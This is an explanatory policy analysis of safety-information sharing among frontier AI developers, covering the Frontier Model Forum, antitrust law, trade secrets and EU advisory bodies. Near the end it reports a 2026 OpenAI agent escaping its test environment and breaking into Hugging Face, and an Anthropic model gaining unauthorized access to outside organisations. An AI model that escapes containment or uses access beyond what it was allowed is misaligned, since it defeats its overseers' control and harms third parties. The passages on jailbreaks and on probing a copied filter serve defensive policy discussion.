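The White House commitments asked companies to set up or join a forum for sharing safety information, and the Frontier Model Forum launched the same month. In March 2025 all six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to exchange information with each other. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary.

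The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as a "jailbreak" (a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards) or a method of planting bad examples in its training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might attack and by what route.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

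Suppose Alder and Cedar were both members when thieves stole Alder's weights in March 2027. The thieves used a contractor's account, which is a route of attack and so fits the second category. Alder's security team could send the details through the Forum's confidential system, and Cedar could lock the contractor out the same day. Under the state laws, Cedar might have to wait ten months for an annual report that doesn't mention the contractor. The agreement would also cover the near miss in which an alarm stopped the thieves, even though Alder probably wouldn't have to report it to anyone.

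Cedar may not use the warning however it likes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses. Members may use what they receive to:

- detect threats, monitor for misuse, look for weaknesses in their own systems and prepare for incidents;
- test models, train them more safely and strengthen safeguards;
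- do safety research and write internal safety rules.

Cedar could therefore use the news of the theft to check its own accounts, but not to win over Alder's customers. The limits probably matter most for the third category, since Cedar would also learn about Alder's progress from a warning that Alder's unreleased model can design a pathogen.

Before the agreement was complete, the Forum tried a simpler way of sharing information. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers working on the same problems at other members. The notifications added little new information, but they reached the people who could act on what had been published.

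Outsiders know much less about what happens when a member holds something back. The full agreement isn't public, and *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, points out that this leaves open how the Forum enforces it, "if at all". The Forum itself describes the sharing as voluntary, so a member that sends nothing is probably not in breach.

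### Mostly threats, and some methods

All three categories describe something that can go wrong, and Cedar's filter fits none of them. Developers may use the shared information to strengthen safeguards, but the information itself is about the attack.

Knowing about attacks still helps. Alder's filter lets through 40 of 1,000 disguised requests. Suppose Cedar shares its collection of known disguises, and half of Alder's 40 failures use one of them. If Alder trains its filter to catch all of those, it will miss 20 requests, or 2 percent. Cedar would have helped without revealing anything about how its own filter works. But Cedar's filter misses only 0.4 percent, and Alder would have to work out how to match that by itself.

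Members seem to have gone somewhat beyond the three categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should respond to "dual-use" prompts, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, along with data for testing the responses. For example, a question about how a toxin works could come from a medical student or a poisoner. Such guidance is a mitigation method that other developers can reuse.

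In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing their methods for detecting "adversarial distillation", according to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a business advice post that cites Bloomberg. Distillation is training a new model on a stronger model's answers, in this case in violation of the stronger model's terms of service. In June, the director of the Frontier Model Forum warned Congress that the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

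Detection methods are reusable, so this shows that direct competitors can exchange safeguards when they want to. However, distillation also costs the three companies money, because the copies compete with their products. This gave them a commercial reason to cooperate against it, whereas Cedar has no such reason to give away its weapon filter.

The Forum reports that its first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. That is plausible, but its updates don't include the number of items members exchanged or how much any safeguard improved. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had also allocated more than $10 million for AI security research and evaluations since its founding nearly three years earlier. Even if the six members had paid for all of it, $10 million would be roughly $600,000 per company per year, which is very little for companies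 of this size.

The Forum argues for keeping the exchange voluntary. It warns that companies will share less if they fear that doing so will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and it says a sharing scheme shouldn't trigger duties to report to a regulator. It also prefers voluntary channels to compulsory reports for near misses and other early warnings, because broad reporting rules would send officials too many unimportant cases.

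This argument is good for embarrassing information, since Alder would be more open with Cedar about its contractor if the conversation couldn't lead to a fine. It is much weaker for a safeguard that works, because Cedar would hardly be punished for having a good filter. Cedar risks losing its lead over Alder by sharing the filter, and a voluntary scheme doesn't remove that risk. Cedar's lawyers might also worry about antitrust law, on which Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance.

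### Developers outside the Forum

In March 2025 only members of the Frontier Model Forum could take part in the exchange. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it intended to try voluntary sharing with other companies, starting with frontier developers, and in May it was still "working to expand" the scheme. Its web page, *FMF Information Sharing*, continued to list the same three categories in mid-2026.

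Non-members can read what the Forum publishes on its website, including general guidance on safety practices, but they don't get the private warnings. The Forum also plans to distribute tools that are too dangerous to publish, and non-members presumably wouldn't get those either.

xAI is an interesting case because it signed both the safety chapter of the EU Code and the September accord, but doesn't belong to the Forum. Its regular meetings with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI under the accord could give it some of the same information. Amazon and Microsoft are in the opposite position, as members of the Forum whose chief executives aren't among the accord's reported signatories.

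The companies outside the Forum may well need it most. In the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, reviewers graded four members and five non-members, and every member ranked above every non-member.

| | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D | Yes |
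| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | No |

Membership probably didn't cause much of this difference. Companies that already cared about safety founded the Forum, and the reviewers don't see most of the exchange. But if users refused by Alder's model can go to a company with weaker safeguards, an exchange among companies with stronger safeguards leaves out the companies where a better filter would prevent the most harm.

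### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the public disclosures of 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, but the average was 54 percent in the version published by the conference and 52 percent in another version.

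Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over 50 percent.

A company that scored zero here may still have guarded its weights well, because the study measured only what companies had made public, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. The same limit affects any score for sharing between developers. If Cedar sent Alder its filter privately and neither company mentioned it, a researcher relying on public documents would find nothing, while a company that published vague blog posts about cooperation could score better. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. This would fix part of the problem, but not for information that is too dangerous to publish.

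The AI Safety Index is broader. Its July 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got their best grade for information sharing, but that grade measures openness in general, much of which has nothing to do with safeguards. In the summer 2025 edition, for example, companies could earn credit for publishing the standing instructions they give their models or for answering the OECD's questionnaire.

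In that edition, mitigation research fell under "existential safety," which covered a company's technical safety research, its support for outside researchers, and its plans for controlling very advanced AI. If the 2026 grades rest on similar indicators, the best companies got a B+ or B- for sharing information and a D+ for the area that includes mitigation research. The four existential safety indicators also cover strategy, so a company with a strong research team could get a low grade because reviewers didn't believe its plans. The index is a panel's judgment, and eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs.

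Companies can respond through the index's survey. Five took part for the first time in the winter 2025 edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The survey gives reviewers some information that isn't in public documents, but the companies choose what to include. Companies have also defended the voluntary approach itself. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, supporters describe the commitments as a good first step that was faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see early versions of possible rules. That defense has some merit, since state laws on safety frameworks require something that companies had earlier promised in Seoul. No similar laws have followed the promises to share.

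Disclosures about individual products show the same pattern as company-wide promises. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of 30 AI agents, based on public information and correspondence with the developers. The developers shared plenty about what their agents could do, but withheld the evidence about safety practices that outsiders would need to assess the risks.

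### A paper without the code

Suppose Cedar publishes a paper about its filter. The paper explains the filter's general design, describes how Cedar generated disguised requests to train it, and reports that the filter misses 0.4 percent of such requests. Cedar does not share the code, the training examples or the test requests.

This would not breach any of the promises. Cedar has researched how to reduce a risk, as the G7 code recommends, and has shared the research, which the code only encourages. Under the Seoul commitments, companies do not have to publish anything that would raise risk. A reviewer who scores public documents would very likely give Cedar credit for the paper, and Cedar deserves some, because Alder now knows roughly how to build a much better filter.

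Alder's engineers spend six months rebuilding the filter from the paper. Their version misses 1.5 percent of requests on Alder's own test, down from 4 percent, but they can't tell why it falls short of Cedar's 0.4 percent. Their copy may be worse because the paper left out something important about the training examples, or it may be just as good and Alder's test is harder. Running the copy on Cedar's test requests would settle the question. If it missed 0.4 percent of those too, the engineers could stop looking for a mistake. If it missed 1.5 percent, they would know that something was missing from the paper.

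The test requests may be more useful to Alder than the code, even though they wouldn't block any attacks. They would also let outsiders check whether the 0.4 percent figure is correct.

Cedar has legitimate reasons for keeping all this private. The training examples may contain real information about weapons, and an attacker with the code could try millions of disguised requests on a private copy of the filter until one worked. Cedar may also have a commercial reason, if its filter blocks fewer harmless chemistry questions than Alder's and customers prefer it, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

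One way to tell them apart is to ask who else gets the material. The danger of publishing weapon requests is a good reason to keep them off a website, but a much weaker one to withhold them from a vetted competitor with a secure channel. The commenter on the Frontier Model Forum thought companies might approve sharing sensitive research with other developers even if they wouldn't publish it, and the Forum's plan to distribute tools that are too sensitive for release would suit Cedar's test set well. If Cedar refused to share the test set even through the Forum, safety would no longer be a convincing explanation, although fear of antitrust law might be.

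## Antitrust, trade secrets and dangerous information

Cedar can give three reasons for withholding its filter even from a vetted competitor: it fears breaking antitrust law, the filter is a trade secret, and the filter's details would help attackers. Each reason is sometimes sound, but each also suits a company that wants to keep its lead. The law itself stops developers from sharing in fewer cases than the 2026 argument over antitrust might suggest.

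### How US law treats cooperation between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, so a court first has to find an agreement. If Cedar publishes its filter or delays a model on its own initiative, it has agreed with nobody and Section 1 doesn't apply.

If there is an agreement, the court usually applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", which means that the court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

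Sharing a safeguard therefore carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to delay a product. If Cedar gives Alder its filter, Alder's chatbot gets safer and neither company has promised to sell less. A court would most likely apply the rule of reason and find little harm. If the two companies instead agree not to release new models before October, customers get less from both, and a court could treat the agreement as a per se illegal limit on output.

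Good intentions may not make such a deal legal. Felstead cites a Supreme Court case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but doubts that a developer's lawyers would want to spend years in court testing this.

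Sharing safeguards can also break the law if companies use it to avoid competing on safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, which had agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without royalties. The department alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing the equipment. A company gains little by developing such equipment first if it has to give the result away. The carmakers settled. Cedar and Alder would run a similar risk if they shared the filter and agreed to stop looking for a better one.

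An article in the competition journal ProMarket goes further and warns that an alliance of AI companies could violate Section 1 by sharing sensitive information and best practices. That warning seems too broad when applied to sharing a filter, but it would be fair if the engineers also discussed prices or launch dates.

Company lawyers are so careful because successful antitrust plaintiffs get three times what they lost. If a court found that a joint delay had cost ten million subscribers $5 each, the companies would owe $150 million instead of $50 million.

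### Existing ways to get legal cover

A company can ask the antitrust authorities about a plan before acting on it. The Justice Department issues business review letters stating whether it intends to challenge the plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives advisory opinions. Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute and Crane object in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that both processes often take months. That is too slow for a warning about an attack already under way, but would be tolerable for a filter that Alder will use for years.

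The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the authorities within 90 days of signing a written agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, which would be $50 million in the example above. Schnabel and Crane consider the statute mostly unsuitable for AI safety, because researchers who need to talk quickly don't have a formal contract. The statute also doesn't protect agreements that require partners to share inventions made outside the venture, so it suits a joint project to build the next filter better than a handover of the one Cedar already has.

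The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. That probably includes details of the contractor's account that thieves used to reach Alder's weights. It is much less likely to include a new way of phrasing a request for a nerve agent, because that is an attack on how the model responds to requests rather than on a computer network. Senator Schiff's office (2026) argues that companies have no equivalent protection when they share information about AI threats.

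The 2015 act could also lapse. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has kept it in force with short extensions. According to ArcaMax, a long-term renewal was still held up in June 2026, partly by political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would extend the act through fiscal 2035.

Developers also have less general guidance than before, because in late 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement. Even so, Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the 2026 debate suggests.

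### Competition law in the EU

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements. It is unrelated to Article 101 of the AI Act, which covers fines. An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, passes a fair share of the benefit to consumers, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in the market.

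Companies have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so it can't give AI developers a waiver, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. It has since written one soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors, which covers sustainability standards. The Commission can still offer informal guidance on new questions, but doesn't have to.

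A separate EU regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements from antitrust rules if the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25 percent. The exemption applies only if all the partners get full access to the final results. Two small developers could use it to build a filter together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might well exceed the limit, depending on how the Commission defined the market, and would then have to assess for themselves whether their agreement was legal.

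The Commission has already had to distinguish useful technical cooperation from collusion over a safeguard. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as developing a software platform together for dosing the cleaning fluid. By analogy, Cedar and Alder could develop a filter together, but they couldn't agree to settle for missing 1 percent of weapon requests.

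### The dispute of 2026

The main proposal in Congress is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on July 23. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill the same day. The American Institute of Physics's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists nine co-sponsors from both parties for the House version. Neither version has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

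The bill would protect two kinds of conduct:

- **Sharing.** Companies could exchange information or "assistance", including software, data and staff, to deal with listed risks. These include theft of models by hostile states, help with weapons, and loss of human control.
- **Delay.** Companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice.

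In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose. Recipients would also need internal controls on other uses of what they received.

Supporters also tried to pass an exemption through the annual defense bill. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year. In the House, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* had similar wording but protected exchanges of information about coordinating a delay, whereas the July bill explicitly protects agreements to delay.

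The issue reached a wider public in September, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that developers must slow improvements in AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations between competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about the pace, and two days after the essay he said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

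On September 18, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). This could harm paid subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

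The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. If a court accepts this, companies will have a reason not to ask whether a plan is legal, which would make the existing routes for asking less useful. But the suit is about the pace of development, so it gives Cedar little reason to withhold a filter.

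### The case for an exemption and the case against

Schnabel and Crane make the fullest case for the bill, which their institute helped to shape. They argue that safety work is a collective problem, because a company that takes extra time to test a model falls behind its rivals. For example, several developers might be willing to give the government more than 30 days with a new model, but only if the others did too, and fear of antitrust law stops them from making that agreement.

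Their best evidence is testimony to Congress from Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. He said members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, which means copying a model through its answers, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. However, countering distillation might involve several companies jointly refusing to serve a suspected copier, which could look like a boycott, while giving Alder a filter raises no such problem.

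They also have a precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed the 2015 act anyway. Statements from federal agencies don't bind state authorities or private plaintiffs, such as the consumers who brought the September lawsuit.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and offers a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Some officials also suspect that the leading companies would use safety as a cover for protecting themselves from competition. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).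 In October the Trump administration described the request as digging a moat (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The survey collects anonymous comments from a panel that a business group chose, so it doesn't measure opinion in the profession. It also asked only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. An expert who opposes an exemption for that could easily think that sharing a filter is fine, with or without an exemption.

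### Four exchanges between Alder and Cedar

The two sides are partly arguing about different conduct. The table applies US law and the July bill to four things that Alder and Cedar might do.

| Exchange | Antitrust risk today | What the July bill would change |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar warns Alder about a new disguise that gets past filters | Low | Near certainty instead of probable safety |
| Cedar gives Alder its filter | Low, if no business plans come with it | The same, including for code, data and engineers |
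| Both agree to release no model whose filter misses more than 1 percent | Depends on how they set and use the limit | Protection after notice to the Justice Department |
| Both stop developing new models for six months | High | Protection after notice to the Justice Department |

The warning needs no exemption, because it leaves both companies free to compete and it's hard to see which customer could claim to have lost money because Alder's filter improved. Schnabel and Crane themselves presume that existing law allows some sharing about AI risks, but they worry about delay, since an engineer who must wait for a lawyer's opinion may not call. As Felstead argued in Lawfare in March, merely believing that the authorities might act can deter a cautious company. Clear guidance would remove most of that fear.

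Cedar's lawyers have somewhat more to check with the filter, because the code could reveal something about Cedar's next product. They can remove those parts, keep sales staff out of the meetings and write down that both companies remain free to develop something better. If Cedar still refuses to share the filter, antitrust law is mostly an excuse. The bill's supporters seem to expect such excuses. In a press release from Senator Schiff's office, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI predicts that companies able to coordinate without legal risk will "lose the excuse for staying silent". But they could still stay silent, because the bill doesn't require anyone to share.

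The 1 percent limit is harder to judge. It would force Alder, whose filter misses 4 percent, to improve before its next release. It would give Cedar no reason to improve on 0.4 percent but wouldn't stop Cedar from doing so, so it is a minimum standard, unlike the agreement that got the German carmakers fined. However, the two companies might use the limit against a startup that can't afford a good filter, for instance by persuading cloud providers not to host the startup. An independent standards body with an open process, which one of the Chamber's experts suggested, would lower that risk. The case for an exemption is fairly weak here.

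Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the antitrust risk is small, but no company can count on the others to do the same. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies. A formal agreement is the riskiest option because a plaintiff would use the commitments, checks and penalties that make it work to prove that the companies restricted output together.

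Schnabel and Crane are right that guidance can't fully solve this. But the July bill would give the companies a lot of freedom to delay products. It sets no maximum length for a delay. The companies must notify the Justice Department but don't need its approval, and the notice stays secret, so customers might not know why a product was late. The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, boycotts and market division from the sharing clause, but not from the delay clause. A company would still have to prove that safety was its exclusive purpose, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a careless rival catch up. These protections are real, but they mostly depend on someone going to court, so the critics have a better argument against the delay clause than against the sharing clause.

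Felstead sees a statute as a cleaner solution. If the law required developers to stop at a certain level of danger, those that stopped would be obeying it rather than conspiring. The same applies to safeguards. If a law required Cedar to give Alder its filter, Cedar couldn't plausibly cite antitrust law as a reason to refuse, though it would still have to keep prices and launch plans out of the exchange.

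### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The law protects the owner against theft and leaks, but doesn't stop the owner from sharing the information. Trade secret law therefore can't prevent Cedar from sharing a filter it owns entirely, but it can if part of the filter belongs to someone else, such as a company that supplied training examples under a confidentiality contract.

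Cedar can share the filter with Alder and still keep it a trade secret if Alder signs a confidentiality agreement, whereas publishing the code would end the protection. Cedar could also charge a license fee. Sharing would mean Cedar is no longer the only company with the filter, but that is a business reason to withhold it, not a legal one.

The business reason still matters to lawmakers, because a duty to share for free could discourage research. If Cedar and Alder must hand over every new safeguard, each might wait for the other to pay for the next one. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the trade group NetChoice also warns that a federal bill's audit and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk.

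The US Constitution sets another limit. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. The government may therefore owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. The court saw no such problem with data that a company submitted knowing the government might disclose it. Congress could probably make sharing a condition of selling future models, but it would have more trouble disclosing files that developers had already submitted in confidence.

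### The redacted evidence about Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could accelerate other developers.

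Redacting information that would help rivals build stronger models protects its commercial value and, if faster progress is dangerous, also limits risk. A reader of the redacted version can't tell how much each purpose mattered.

The effect of a sharing duty would have depended on its wording. The dropped clause in the third draft of the EU Code covered tools and best practices for assessing and mitigating risk. Under a similar duty, Anthropic might have had to share a method for measuring how much AI speeds up research, but probably not the underlying data, which is neither a tool nor a safeguard. A duty to publish all evidence relevant to safety would have covered the data. If Anthropic is right about the effect of publishing the data, this would mainly have sped up progress at other companies without providing a new way to reduce risk. A duty with the usual exception for trade secrets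 would have changed very little, because Anthropic could have made the same redactions.

A duty to show the full version to a regulator would have been more useful. Officials could have checked whether each redaction was justified and asked for a summary of anything that wasn't sensitive. METR already did part of this as an outsider, by reviewing the evidence and publishing a conclusion. But Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, and everyone else has to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

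### Details that help attackers

Some facts about a safeguard make it easier to defeat. Suppose an attacker has a 0.4 percent chance of getting past Cedar's filter with each new disguise, and Cedar closes an account after five blocked requests. The attacker then has about a 2 percent chance of success per account. With a private copy of the filter, the attacker can test a thousand disguises without Cedar noticing and has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one that works, even though the filter blocks the same share of disguises as before.

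Cryptographers usually publish their designs, because a good cipher stays secure as long as its key is secret. A filter trained on examples has no key to change after a leak. Cedar would have to retrain it, and the attacker's old disguises might still work.

In a few cases, the law also prohibits sharing dangerous information. Export controls can prohibit sending certain technical information abroad, and they might cover the weapons examples in Cedar's training data. Schnabel and Crane recount that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026. Where no such rule applies, the danger is still a reason to choose recipients carefully, and Cedar can separate the material by how much harm it could do.

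| Material | Recipients | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| General design, miss rate, and weaknesses that Cedar has repaired | Anyone | Once the repairs work |
| Code, training method and current disguises | Developers with strong security | As soon as they can protect it |
| Weapons examples and test requests | A few vetted testers | No public release |

The testers could also run Cedar's test requests on the copy of the filter that Alder built from Cedar's paper. They could then tell Alder only the score and the kinds of request that got through, so that Alder would never have to see a dangerous example.

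Delaying publication works best when the danger is temporary. If Cedar finds a disguise that defeats every company's filter, it can warn the others privately, give them time to retrain, and then publish. This is harder with developers that release their models' weights. They can fix the version on their own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter, so a disguise that works against the model itself may keep working on those copies for years.

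Every extra recipient also adds some risk of a leak. If each company that holds the filter has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with five companies and 33 percent with twenty. Cedar could reasonably use those numbers to argue against giving the code to the whole industry, but they are a much weaker argument against giving it to Alder alone.

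## Advisory bodies and public AI safety institutes

If Cedar won't trust Alder with its test requests, a public body could hold them and run them on Alder's copy of the filter. Since 2023, governments have set up several bodies whose staff could do this. These bodies may see models or documents from more than one developer, so they are also well placed to notice when one company has solved a problem that others still have. None of them has the power to compel developers on its own authority.

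An advisory body is a public or officially chaired group that can't penalize a developer. The weakest ones only advise, usually in general terms. Others may warn an authority about a particular model, test models, or request information. If a body can also compel developers to answer or make changes, and fine them for refusing, it is a regulator, like the EU's AI Office.

| Body | Founding text | Strongest power | Access to models |
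|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Article 68 of the AI Act | Warn, and ask the Commission to request information | Only through the Commission |
| EU Advisory Forum | Article 67 of the AI Act | Advise | None |
| Code's Signatory Taskforce | Its own rules of procedure | Advise | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department announcement, 2025 | Test | By agreement |
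| UK AI Security Institute | Government policy paper, 2023 | Test | By agreement |
| International network of institutes | Joint mission statement, 2024 | Advise | Through its members |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Advise | None |

### The EU's Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the Panel's 60 experts on June 1, 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most are academics. According to the Commission, no country may have more than three members, and each member has signed a declaration of confidentiality. The members include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code's safety chapter.

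Suppose some Panel members suspect that Birch's new model can help design a pathogen. Article 90, which the Commission summarizes on its page *Article 90*, lets the Panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that seems to pose a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or to belong in the systemic-risk category. At least a simple majority of members must agree, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so an alert about Birch needs 31 votes. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may use its enforcement powers to investigate, but the alert doesn't oblige it to act.

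Under Article 91, the Panel can send the Commission a substantiated request for information even if it doesn't suspect a particular model, and the Commission may then ask a developer for whatever the Panel needs for its tasks. One of those tasks is helping to develop methods for evaluating models. In principle, the Panel could ask the Commission to find out how Alder, Birch and Cedar each disguise their test requests, and use the answers to design one common test. The test could be public even though the answers would stay confidential. It might also carry legal weight, since Article 55 calls for standardized evaluation protocols.

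This is probably the closest the Act comes to a power to pool what developers know. It works less well for safeguards, because the Panel's listed tasks include developing ways to measure models' capabilities but not ways to make them safer.

When the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92, for instance after an alert, it can appoint outside experts, including Panel members, to do the work. They could get access to the model's programming interface or even its source code. An expert who examined Cedar's model this way might learn why its filter works so well, but could not share this with Alder.

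### The Panel's first case

The Panel's first case arose from two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

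On October 9, the Panel held a special meeting on loss of control. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand the same day. The Panel has since contributed questions to the requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission asked the two companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

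The question about changes is the most useful for mitigation, because a good answer would describe fixes that other companies could copy. If OpenAI has found a better way to isolate agents during tests, the AI Office and Panel members may now learn about it, but Google would still have to find out from OpenAI.

The companies may not have had to answer. Constantin writes that, according to lawyers, the Act doesn't cover the incidents because it exempts research and testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The AI Office has a good counterargument if the model involved, or a closely related one, was already on the market, since the exemption doesn't cover those models. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, outsiders will learn about such tests mostly when a developer chooses to tell them.

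The Panel met in person for the first time on November 23 and discussed its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. The Commission recruited some members for their expertise in technical mitigations, but mitigation wasn't a separate topic.

### The Advisory Forum and the Taskforce

The Advisory Forum represents a wider range of interests, with members from companies, universities and civil society, and permanent seats for EU agencies such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA. On November 16 it adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one each for commercial and non-commercial members, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The AI Office suggested AI companions and AI agents as subjects for advice. The Forum could recommend that developers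 share safeguards for agents, but it has no power to ask a developer what those safeguards are.

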